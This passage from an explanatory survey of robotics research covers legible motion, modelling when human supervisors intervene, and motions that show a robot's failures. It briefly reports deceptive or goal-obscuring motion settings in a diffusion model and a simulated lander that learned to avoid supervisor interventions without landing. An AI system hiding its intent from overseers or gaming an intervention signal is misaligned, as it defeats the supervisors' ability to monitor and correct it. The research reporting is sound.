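4. It recalculates the gradient for the new path and repeats.

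When there are two goals, the gradient at every point is parallel to the line from the wrong goal to the right one, so the path bulges away from the wrong goal, as in the example. The calculation produced this exaggeration, a standard principle of animation, without the researchers programming the robot to use it.

The gradient never reaches zero in this case, so the path keeps bulging. In the two-goal example, if the robot swung out to (5, 1.5) before turning back, its path would be three times as long as the straight one, yet the formula would put the right-hand goal at 0.87 when the robot reached (5, 1.5). The distance travelled cancels out of the formula, so a detour never counts as evidence against both goals. A real observer would probably conclude that the robot was broken or heading somewhere else.

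Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit, β, on the cost of the path:

C(path) ≤ β

They call the set of paths within this limit a trust region, because they trust the formula to describe observers only there. While the cost is below β, the planner takes ordinary steps. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and adds a small correction to bring the cost back to β. The path can still change shape, for example by bulging earlier and less toward the end, but its cost can't rise above β. In the two-goal example, a limit of 5% extra length would allow the path through (1, 1.5) but not the one through (5, 1.5).

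The planner may also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best possible, so its result can depend on the path it starts from. In some scenes, it can do little to make the goal clearer. If three objects stand in a row and the robot's goal is the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because curving to either side would suggest the object on that side.

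### What the first observers saw

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human actor reaching for one of two objects close together. The researchers designed the paths by hand so that one scored higher for legibility and the other for predictability. This first experiment therefore tested the formulas but not the planner.

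Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it was given. Participants averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically reliable but small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. The advantage was also weaker for the human actor. People judged the actor's legible reach accurately but took longer to answer, and Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that even slightly odd human movement makes observers less confident.

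Other participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, but HERB's predictable path scored no higher than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came in from the side. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

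This is a serious problem for the method, because C is supposed to describe what the observer expects, and these observers didn't agree. Experience with the robot may help. Dragan reports a follow-up in which 16 people first watched HERB reach for an object in a different place, and about 70% then chose the direct path as the closer match to their expectations. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the formula may work better for supervisors who know a robot than for people who have never seen it move.

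A second experiment tested the planner and its limit. The researchers recruited 320 people and kept 297 responses. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot following either the most predictable path or one of six paths with limits that doubled from β = 10 to β = 320. People identified the goal better on every path with a limit of at least 20 than on the predictable path, and they did best at 40. The limit explained about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the first experiment.

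The researchers expected the scores to fall above β = 40, but the scores levelled off. At the highest limits, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so the stopping times didn't show what they thought midway through the motion. The researchers then showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal. People were more accurate and confident with the β = 40 path than with the predictable path or the β = 320 path. Those who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

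The results support having a limit, but a designer can't tell from them what it should be. β is in the units of the cost function, so 40 applies only to this dot in this scene. Everyone in these experiments watched videos, but in 2015 Dragan and colleagues published a study of people working beside a legible robot.

### Viewpoint and clutter

The original formula measures the path in three-dimensional space, but a supervisor sees it from one position. In the two-goal example, suppose a camera is far to the right, looking along the line that joins the goals. The goals overlap in the picture and the exaggerated curve bends towards the camera, so at the halfway point the straight and exaggerated paths look almost the same.

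Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa adapted the score in 2016 by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's view before calculating the probabilities. In this version, a curve the observer can't see doesn't raise a path's score. If the goals overlap completely in that view, no path will help much and the supervisor needs a different camera.

In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested whether viewpoint affects how well people can guess a robot's goal. They showed 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles, and the share who guessed correctly varied with the angle. Most legibility scores ignore the angle and so gave each reach the same value from every side. Dragan's score also rated the straight reach as more legible, contrary to the participants' guesses, and the camera-based version partly had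 the same error. With only two reaches, the experiment can't show how often such errors happen.

The same researchers ran a larger comparison of ten scores from six papers. They filmed a real robot arm making eight reaches towards one of three objects and stopped the videos after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. Then 640 people guessed the target. Most of the scores had correlations of around 0.5 with the share of people who guessed correctly, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best score used people's own guesses as an input, so it takes about as much work as running the experiment. Some scores had negative correlations because they penalised longer paths, although people guess better when they have seen more of the path.

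Wallkotter and colleagues used the published settings rather than tuning the scores to their scenes, so careful tuning might improve the results. As they stand, the correlations are too weak for a designer to assume that people will understand a path because it scores well, so designers still need to test the path with people.

Most of these experiments used only a few objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 scattered over a table. After each part of the movement, participants ranked the objects they thought the robot might be reaching for. The researchers compared an existing planner by Bodden and colleagues with a new one based on potential fields, in which imaginary forces pull the robot's hand toward the target and push it away from every other object. The strength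 of each push depends on how cluttered the table is and how close the object lies to the direct path.

The two planners did about equally well with five objects, but the new one was significantly more legible with 20. The older planner tends to keep the hand high until it is above the target and then lower it. The new one keeps the hand lower and steers it around the other objects, which may make it easier to see which object it is approaching. A method that works with few objects may therefore do worse on a cluttered table, where a supervisor most needs help.

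### Learning what observers expect

The weakest part of the original method is the cost function, because a researcher has to guess what observers consider efficient. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes learning this from examples. A neural network estimates how strongly each position along a path suggests a particular goal. The program adds up the estimates for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. Because the network evaluates one goal at a time, it can handle scenes with more or fewer goals than the training scenes had.

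The researchers trained the network on 100,000 simulated paths. In scenes it had not seen before, its answers matched four existing scores between 88% and almost 100% of the time. But the training labels also came from those scores, including Dragan's, and no person judged any of the paths. The network therefore learned to imitate formulas that agree only moderately with people's judgments. Training it on human guesses could fix this, but it needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy. Wallkötter and colleagues consider that too many to label by hand.

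### Choosing how much to exaggerate

Diffusion models can also produce legible motion. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded movements and a network learns to remove it. To produce a new movement, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. Designers can steer the result by giving the network extra information, such as the goal or the style of movement they want.

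*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a legibility setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). The researchers generated many curved paths to each goal and scored them by how clearly each position pointed to that goal, giving more weight to early positions. They then ranked the paths by score and converted the ranks into values of the legibility setting. One network generates a path for the chosen value, and a second turns that path into robot actions.

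In simulated reaching tasks with the dial at 1, the robot reached its goal every time. Its paths scored about as well as those of Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method that always aims for the most legible movement. As the researchers turned the dial up, the paths became steadily more legible.

Shi and colleagues describe 0 as the predictable setting, but it is only the middle of the legibility ranking, and a path there need not be the most efficient or the one people expect. The negative settings are meant to make the goal hard to read. The researchers suggest this could be useful against an adversary, and Dragan had already extended the original formula to deceptive motion. A supervisor would want to know that nobody had chosen a negative setting.

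In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) use an ellipse covering the area between the robot and its target to choose how the robot moves. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The researchers left the original diffusion model unchanged and trained two small additional networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth.

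They tested this in simulation with an arm reaching for one of two blocks. When the blocks were easy to confuse, the new method kept the arm further from the wrong one than the original model did, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.52, but efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Legibility Diffuser kept the arm further away still, at 0.89, but its efficiency was only 0.13. When the blocks were easy to tell apart, the new method raised efficiency from 0.65 to 0.80. They also ran it on a real arm, where generating each movement took about five seconds.

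It makes sense to exaggerate only where it helps, because a needless detour wastes time and may confuse people. But neither diffusion study asked anyone to guess the robot's goal. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues measured legibility by the arm's distance from the wrong block, which would also increase if the arm moved away from both blocks. Shi and colleagues used a similar distance measure and their own score. Earlier scores matched people's guesses only loosely, so we don't yet know whether the dial or the ellipse helps an observer.

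### What the legibility score measures

All these methods reward a robot for revealing which goal it is heading for. The original score depends on the possible goals, the observer's prior beliefs and the path the observer expects. It has no term for whether the goal is safe or whether the robot can reach it.

In the two-goal example, the right-hand goal could be an empty box or a co-worker's hand, and its probability at (1, 1.5) would still be 0.73. The score would also be the same if the robot couldn't lift what it found there. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the prior could account for the observer's view of what the robot can do, since people won't expect a robot to attempt something they think is beyond it. The prior would then reflect what people believe the robot can do, which may be wrong.

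A designer can include obstacles in the cost function, because observers expect a robot to keep clear of them. Even then, making the motion more legible can bring the robot closer to an obstacle. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the predictable path passes an obstacle at a comfortable distance, but optimizing the path to show that the goal is on the right moves it much closer. This could make an observer doubt that the robot has detected the obstacle.

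## How can motion show that the robot has seen a hazard?

A robot with good sensors and quick steering can safely drive straight at an obstacle for longer than most people would like. If its supervisor worries before it turns, they may conclude that it hasn't detected the obstacle and step in unnecessarily. McPherson and colleagues tried to prevent this by estimating where each supervisor would step in and having the robots turn there.

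Pedestrians also seem to read an early reaction as a good sign. The 2023 review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when an approaching vehicle slowed early and braked lightly. Early braking also helped them understand more quickly what the vehicle would do.

### The last moment to turn

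Engineers use reachability analysis to work out how long a robot can wait before turning to avoid an obstacle. They define the keep-out set as every state (a position and a heading) in which the robot would be touching an obstacle. They then work backwards to find the backward-reachable set, which contains every state from which even the best steering can't guarantee that the robot stays out of the keep-out set. The remaining states form the safe set.

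Wind or slipping wheels can push a robot off course, so the calculation treats the problem as a game between two players. One steers the robot away from the obstacle, while the other chooses the worst disturbance within fixed limits. A function l gives each state a number that is positive outside the keep-out set and negative inside it, such as the distance to the obstacle's edge. The value of a state x is then:

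V(x) = the lowest l on the path from x, given the best steering and the worst disturbance

The robot is safe as long as V(x) is not negative. If l is the distance to the obstacle, V(x) is the clearance the robot could still keep by taking its best evasive action immediately.

A "minimally invasive" controller lets the robot follow any plan inside the safe set and takes over only at the boundary, where it steers as hard as necessary to keep the robot inside. This wastes little time, but detecting an obstacle may not change the robot's movement until the last moment.

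The vehicles in the experiment moved at 3 units of distance per unit of time and could turn by at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per unit of time. Dividing the speed by the turning rate gives a tightest turning circle with a radius of 3 units. Suppose one of these vehicles, treated as a point, is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1. If it starts its tightest turn at a distance d from that centre, the middle of its turning circle is 3 units to the side, and so √(d² + 3²) from the middle of the obstacle. The two circles don't overlap if this distance is at least 3 + 1, which gives:

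d ≥ √(4² − 3²) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The robot can therefore drive straight until it is 2.65 units from the obstacle's centre and still get past. For a turning circle of radius R and an obstacle of radius r, this distance is √((R + r)² − R²).

### The supervisor's own boundary

McPherson and colleagues suggest that supervisors make a rough version of this calculation in their heads. They draw on cognitive science research suggesting that people predict physical scenes by running a noisy mental simulation. A supervisor may imagine the robot turning more slowly than it really does, and will then arrive at a different safe set.

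The "idealized supervisor" has a personal value function, V_S, based on a possibly mistaken idea of how the robot moves. The supervisor may also want some clearance, μ, and steps in as soon as V_S(x) falls to μ, whether or not the robot is really in danger.

Suppose a supervisor believes that the robot's maximum turning rate is 0.75. The turning circle the supervisor imagines then has a radius of 3/0.75 = 4 units, so the supervisor expects the robot to start turning no later than √(5² − 4²) = 3 units from the obstacle. With the standard controller, a robot that has detected the obstacle keeps driving straight until it is 2.65 units away. A supervisor who wants no extra clearance therefore intervenes unnecessarily at 3 units.

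The robot covers those 0.35 units in about 0.12 units of time. The gap grows quickly if the supervisor also wants some clearance. With μ = 0.5, the same person intervenes at about 3.77 units, more than a unit before the robot needs to turn.

Real people don't step in at the same point every time, because their reactions and their view of the scene vary. The researchers therefore also describe a noisy supervisor, who steps in when V_S reaches μ + w, where w is drawn afresh for each judgement from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

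### Estimating the boundary from interventions

Nobody can see a supervisor's safe set directly, but each intervention shows one state that the person considered too dangerous. The program estimates the rest as follows:

1. It takes a library of candidate models, each with a different maximum turning rate, and calculates a value function for each.
2. For one candidate, it looks up V at each of the p states where the person stepped in.
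3. It estimates μ as the average of these values, μ̂ = (1/p) Σ V(x_j), and the noise from their variance, σ̂² = (1/p) Σ (V(x_j) − μ̂)².
4. It calculates how probable the interventions are under that candidate, repeats the process for the others and keeps the most probable one.

Because the noise is normal, the last step amounts to choosing the candidate turning rate with the smallest σ̂, the one that makes the person's interventions most consistent.

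For example, the supervisor who assumes a rate of 0.75 and wants no clearance steps in when the robot is 3 units from an obstacle dead ahead. If the obstacle's centre is half a unit to one side of the robot's path, a smaller turn is enough, so the same person waits until the robot is 2.18 units short of it. A rate of 0.75 implies that the person wants zero clearance in both cases. The true rate of 1 implies 0.24 in one case and 0.12 in the other, so the person would seem to want different amounts of clearance. The program therefore chooses 0.75. It needs both cases because someone who steps in early for an obstacle dead ahead may think the robot turns slowly or may just want more room.

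The method may still be biased towards low turning rates. It compares the spread of clearances, and clearance changes less with distance if the robot turns slowly. In head-on approaches, the same variation in the distance at which a person intervenes therefore gives a smaller spread of clearances under a candidate with a low turning rate.

### Turning at the supervisor's boundary

The learned controller uses the estimate of the supervisor's safe set in place of the robot's true safe set. In the example, a robot that has detected the obstacle now turns at 3 units instead of 2.65.

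If the estimate is exact, every robot that has detected the obstacle turns at the boundary of the supervisor's safe set and stays inside it. A robot that leaves the set can't have detected the obstacle, so the supervisor needs to step in. The likelihood ratio from the opening example then has no upper limit, because a robot that has detected the obstacle has no chance of leaving the set.

Noise in the supervisor's threshold weakens this conclusion. If the robot turns exactly at μ, the threshold is equally likely to fall before or after the turn on each approach, so half of the unnecessary interventions that a late-turning robot could provoke will still happen. McPherson and colleagues point out that turning earlier, for instance at μ + 2σ, would avoid more than 97% of the states where the person stepped in.

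The table continues the example, assuming μ = 0 and σ = 0.2. It covers only robots that have detected an obstacle directly ahead, so every intervention is unnecessary. The cautious controller calculates its safe set as if the obstacle were twice its real size.

| Controller | Distance at which the robot turns | Clearance left, as the supervisor sees it | Unnecessary interventions per 100 approaches |
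|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.65 | −0.20 | 85 |
| Learned, turning at μ | 3.00 | 0 | 50 |
| Learned, turning at μ + 2σ | 3.63 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Cautious | 4.00 | 0.66 | fewer than 1 |

Turning at 3.63 units removes nearly all unnecessary interventions with a smaller detour than the cautious controller needs. However, the researchers tested the learned controller only at μ, where their model predicts that many of these interventions will remain.

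### The experiment

Participants first drove a simulated vehicle with the keyboard for one minute to learn how it moved. They then watched vehicles drive towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene, and the program fitted a safe set to their choices. Finally, they supervised teams of vehicles in the obstacle-removal task, where each vehicle missed 20% of the obstacles it approached. All the vehicles in a team used the same controller, which was either standard, learned or cautious. Each person compared all three pairs of teams, in a balanced order.

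McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 and analysed data from 11 of them. They counted an intervention as unnecessary if every nearby vehicle had detected the obstacle that the person removed.

They could also predict the results from the second phase's 440 interventions. In 397 of them, a vehicle with the standard controller would still have been driving straight even if it had detected the obstacle. With the cautious controller, this would have been true in 115. For the learned controller, they used half of the total, as the model implies.

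| Controller | Interventions before the robot would turn (of 440) | Predicted unnecessary interventions, relative to standard | Unnecessary interventions per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Cautious | 115 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

Compared with the standard controller, the learned controller reduced unnecessary interventions by 42% (p = 0.033) and the cautious controller reduced them by 63% (p < 0.01). The difference between these two reductions was not statistically significant. The predictions were close to the results, which supports the idea that people intervene near a boundary that an observer can estimate. But the experiment provides no evidence that fitting the boundary to each person works better than keeping the robot well away from every obstacle.

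The participants' boundaries varied a good deal. Three of the 11 learned sets resembled the standard set, so those participants saw little difference between the learned and standard controllers. Three others resembled the cautious set, and the remaining five produced gradual turns that began early. For nine of the 11 people, the learned controller took shorter detours than the cautious one. The researchers therefore expected people to prefer the learned controller, but their stated preferences were close to neutral (p = 0.8). The researchers suspect that people cared more about being able to tell what the robots had detected than about short paths.

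People's ratings of trust were not reliably higher for the learned controller than for the standard one (p = 0.21), though with so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The researchers also treat unnecessary interventions as a measure of distrust. By that measure, trust rose, because these interventions fell from 12.54 to 7.31. The ratings are a reason to distinguish interventions from distrust, since people may step in less often because the robots turn sooner.

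McPherson and colleagues recorded collisions but report no results for collisions or missed interventions. In theory, early turning should reduce both unnecessary and missed interventions, because a robot that has missed an obstacle stands out sooner. But supervisors could also make fewer unnecessary interventions by becoming slower to step in in general, and only a count of missed interventions could rule that out.

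### Supervisors who expect too much of the robot

The model assumes that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility. Suppose one does, and believes that the robot can turn at a rate of 1.5. This supervisor imagines a turning circle with a radius of 2 units and won't worry until the robot is √5 (about 2.24) units from the obstacle. The real robot needed to start turning 2.65 units away. In the experiment, the supervisor could still have saved it by removing the obstacle, but a supervisor who had to take over the steering would be too late. A robot that used the 2.24-unit boundary for its own turns would crash into obstacles it had detected.

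The researchers dealt with this by excluding anyone whose estimated boundary was less cautious than the true one, which probably explains why they analysed 11 people and not 12. The results therefore don't cover the supervisors most likely to step in too late, and there may be many of them outside the laboratory. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) notes that people easily underestimate a robot's inertia, and someone who does will expect it to stop or turn more quickly than it can.

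A controller could protect the robot by using whichever boundary is further from the obstacle, the supervisor's or its own. This wouldn't correct the supervisor's mistake, so they would still wait too long to intervene when a robot failed to detect an obstacle.

People's ideas of how a robot moves also change as they watch it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* treats this learning as something a robot can predict and influence, and describes a study in which a robot arm taught people to operate it better. A supervisor who spends weeks watching robots turn safely at 2.65 units may stop worrying at 3, so the standard controller would cause fewer unnecessary interventions. Someone used to robots that turn early might start to worry even earlier. A boundary estimated once, after a minute of practice, could therefore soon be out of date.

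*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) handled mistaken ideas about movement differently, by inferring from people's actions how they think a system responds and then adjusting the controls so their commands have the effects they expect. This helped people play a game, but it can't help a supervisor who watches without giving commands.

### Hazards that only one of them can see

A supervisor can infer that a robot crossing the boundary has missed the hazard only if the supervisor and the robot's software also agree on what counts as a hazard. A delivery robot may detect a puddle correctly but drive through it because its map classes puddles as passable, and the supervisor will wrongly conclude that it detected nothing. If fog hides an obstacle from the supervisor's camera but not from the robot's radar, the robot will seem to turn for no reason.

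A robot with jammed steering will also cross the boundary, even if it has detected the obstacle. A supervisor who concludes that the robot missed the obstacle would be mistaken, but would still be right to step in.

Some things are hazards only because a person cares about them, such as an expensive rug that a robot's sensors may register as ordinary floor. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people add such hazards to the keep-out set by describing them in words. A vision-language model, which links text to images, finds the object in the robot's camera view and draws a box round it. The software projects the box onto the floor, adds it to the keep-out set and updates the safe set. It starts from the previous solution to save time, since a new hazard usually changes only part of the map.

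The results depended on how people described the hazard. When a command named the floor mat and weights in a home gym, the software marked an area 0.83 times the size of the real one. When a command called them an "exercise station" instead, the marked area was about four times too large. A supervisor would have to notice such an error from the robot's route.

### Why drivers take over

People in the simulated task had only one reason to step in, but real supervisors have others, so a program that treated every real intervention as a judgement about safety would often be wrong. In *Q-OIL*, people supervising robots that were still learning tended to step in when progress stalled, even though a stalled robot can be well inside anyone's safe set. Their corrections were also noisy, with the human action better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

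Drivers who use assistance systems also supervise them, and they intervene for many reasons. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed. They recorded a spoken reason each time they intervened, which produced 3,335 labelled interventions over 4,334 kilometres. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions were matters of personal preference, such as wanting to go faster on a straight road. Another 27.7% were in traffic situations the system wasn't designed to handle, such as giving way. Only 7.0% corrected the system's sensing of vehicles ahead, and a little under half of those involved a vehicle it had failed to detect.

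Drivers who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied with the system, with a correlation of −0.60. This fits the aim of reducing unnecessary interventions, although dissatisfaction may also lead drivers to intervene more.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, come closer to testing the supervisor's boundary on real roads. They collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars were controlling both speed and steering. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver took over and kept following the same vehicle, then applied it to the moments before takeovers to estimate how a person might have driven.

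The model is based on looming, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.1 per second. Starting from each moment, the researchers simulated one second of human driving and compared the result with what the assisted car did. If the assisted car's looming was higher than the model's, the car was braking later or more gently than a typical person would.

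In a study of 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on another vehicle, 308 ended in a takeover. For every extra 0.01 per second of looming beyond the model's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. For a car closing at 5 metres per second, looming increases by about 0.01 per second when the gap shrinks from 50 metres to about 45.

This is what we would expect if drivers step in when a car fails to react where a person would have. However, the model describes drivers' average braking, not what any one driver expected the car to do. Adding the model to measures of the car's current motion also improved predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

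Late braking can mean that a car has missed the vehicle in front, but often it doesn't. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. In the rest, they noted no discrepancy, so the car may have detected the vehicle but braked later than the driver wanted. The recordings can't show which component caused a discrepancy. The 30% figure also doesn't apply to late braking in general, because these cases were unusually dangerous.

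The same data show that stepping in takes time to work. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Removing an obstacle with a click, as in the experiment, has no such delay, so a supervisor who has to take over a real vehicle needs a boundary further out than the experiment suggests.

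### Later models of what people find dangerous

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, base their model of interventions on what the supervisor expects the robot to do, whereas the safe-set model considers only what it could still do. They give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the same mistake would do more harm. Their formula for the probability of an intervention is:

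P(step in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of stepping in. Suppose c is 1 and the person's own action is worth 2. If they expect the robot's action to be worth only 0.5, because it may break a glass jar, they intervene with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. With a plastic jar, the robot's action might be worth 1.5, and the probability falls to 31%.

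In a study with ten people supervising a real arm as it put a block through a hole, this model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions. The model accounts only for the current moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, an assumption McPherson and colleagues had set out to relax.

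Other researchers ask people to show what they consider dangerous instead of inferring it from interventions. In Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, a person moves an arm around a stationary robot that is holding a cup of coffee, at distances that feel nearly dangerous. A neural network learns a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in nearly dangerous ones. The robot may then take only actions that satisfy:

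(h after the action − h now) / Δt + α(h now) ≥ 0

Here Δt is the length of one time step, and α is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with h. If α(h) = h, for example, h can fall by up to 1 per second when it is 1, but by only 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. The robot must therefore approach the boundary more and more slowly. An observer may find this easier to read than a sudden swerve, because the robot starts to react before it reaches the limit. In a food-cutting task, the method prevented all safety violations and completed the task more often than conventional learning from demonstrations. In a user study, people who worked near the coffee-carrying robot perceived it as safe, but a distant supervisor might not judge it the same way.

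Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, had earlier used people's preferences to adjust a similar function on a four-legged robot, balancing caution against performance. Pandey and colleagues, however, used the same setting for everyone during their experiment and calculated each person's personal safety index only afterwards, so the index never affected how the robot drove.

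*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one safety controller to follow many constraints given in words. The controller is meant to interrupt the robot's ordinary policy as little as possible and to enforce only the constraints that people name. Santos and colleagues also built their controller to intervene only when the robot is at risk of breaking a constraint. The standard controller in the 2018 experiment worked on the same principle and caused the most unnecessary interventions by supervisors. If a robot drives straight towards a rug until the last safe moment, a person who has just told it to avoid the rug can't tell whether it has understood.

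Designers could also make the opposite mistake and reward a robot only for avoiding interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, demonstrate this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. An existing method that learns only to avoid interventions kept the lander away from the ground. How much a robot can learn from interventions depends on when they happen. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interventions, but if the supervisor stops just one kind of mistake, many useless policies avoid them too. The lander learned to land when Pronovost and colleagues combined the interventions with its starting policy, which already contained some information about the task.

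## How can motion show what a robot cannot do?

If a robot arm reaches for a cup and stops with its gripper around it, a supervisor can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the battery has run out, the software has crashed or the arm is waiting for permission. Depending on the cause, the right response might be to empty the cup, restart the robot or give a command.

Some researchers have designed movements that a robot can use to show why it failed, after it fails. Others try to give the supervisor more time by showing the robot's weaknesses before work starts or by making its uncertainty visible in how it moves.

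### Acting out an attempt

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a robot whose motion shows both what it is trying to do and why it can't. When the arm can't lift a cup, it keeps its gripper on the cup and heaves its elbow upwards, much as a person might strain at a heavy suitcase. The elbow moves the way the hand would have moved if the arm could lift the cup.

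The robot calculates this motion as an optimisation problem. Let x_f be the position and orientation of the hand at the point of failure, and x_d the position and orientation it would have reached by succeeding. The planner looks for a path ξ, a series of arm postures from ξ_0 to ξ_T, that minimises:

c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ_{t+1} − ξ_t‖²

The cost c decreases as the motion becomes more similar to a successful one. The sum penalises large jumps between postures, which keeps the path smooth, and λ sets the balance between the cost and the sum. Throughout the path, the hand must stay at x_f and the arm must not collide with anything.

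Choosing c is difficult because the hand, which would normally reveal the task, can't move. When the researchers had the arm copy the joint angles of a successful lift, its elbow went down. When they had the elbow and shoulder copy their own movements from a successful push, the robot swung to the left. The version that worked best makes the elbow, shoulder and base copy the missing movement of the hand:

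c = Σ d(movement of each body part, x_d − x_f)

The function d compares two movements, v₁ and v₂, that differ in direction by an angle θ:

d(v₁, v₂) = −‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖ × (cos θ)^k

Because the planner minimises d, it favours large movements in the right direction, and a higher k makes direction matter more. Suppose a successful lift would raise the hand by 10 centimetres, and the elbow can move either 10 centimetres straight up or 20 centimetres at 45 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1, d is −100 for the first option and −141 for the second, so the planner chooses the diagonal movement. With k = 3, which the researchers used in their user studies, the values are −100 and −71, so the planner moves the elbow straight up.

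The calculation takes about half a second if the robot's base stays still and a few seconds if it moves, so a robot could do it after getting stuck.

Kwon and her co-authors made videos of a simulated robot failing at five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. They first ran two studies of 60 people each to settle the details. People found the motion clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly and returned at a moderate speed, and three attempts worked better than one.

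In the main study, 120 people watched either these attempts or a robot that repeatedly backed away and returned to the point where it had failed. They then ranked four possible goals. Of those who saw the attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks, because a hand resting against a shelf gives little indication of the robot's goal, while reaching for a cup already suggests that the robot means to lift it.

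People also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the average rank of the correct one improved from 3.02 to 1.98. This result is better than it looks because one of the other options was that the robot wasn't strong enough, and no movement could show whether the arm was weak or the cup was heavy. People who had watched the attempts were also correct more often when they described the goal and the cause in their own words, before seeing any options.

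The attempt helps a supervisor mainly by ruling out other explanations. A robot with a flat battery or crashed software can't heave its elbow upwards, whereas a motionless arm fits every explanation on the list. Although both robots failed at the same tasks, participants who compared them also rated the one that made attempts as more trustworthy, presumably because it communicated more clearly.

Kwon and colleagues note that their method covers only tasks in which something blocks the hand. It can't express a failed grasp or a mistake in perception. The arm that put a flask in the bin in the betting study met no resistance, so the method would not have applied to it.

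### Showing critical states beforehand

A robot attempting a task reveals a limit only when it reaches it, which is too late for a car that can't cope with a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) suggests showing people how a policy behaves in critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot, before they decide whether to use it. Someone who watches a car for an hour will mostly see situations in which almost any action would do, such as an empty motorway, where the car can speed up or slow down a little without much consequence. If a car in front brakes hard, though, the car must brake at once.

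The researchers give two definitions of a critical state. One is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For a state s and actions a, with π(a|s) as the probability that the policy chooses a, the entropy is:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

A state is critical if H(s), the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in that state, is below a chosen threshold. A policy that gives three actions equal probability has an entropy of 1.10. If it gives one action 98% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.11, which suggests that the choice of action matters.

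The other definition uses the action value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the robot takes action a now. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

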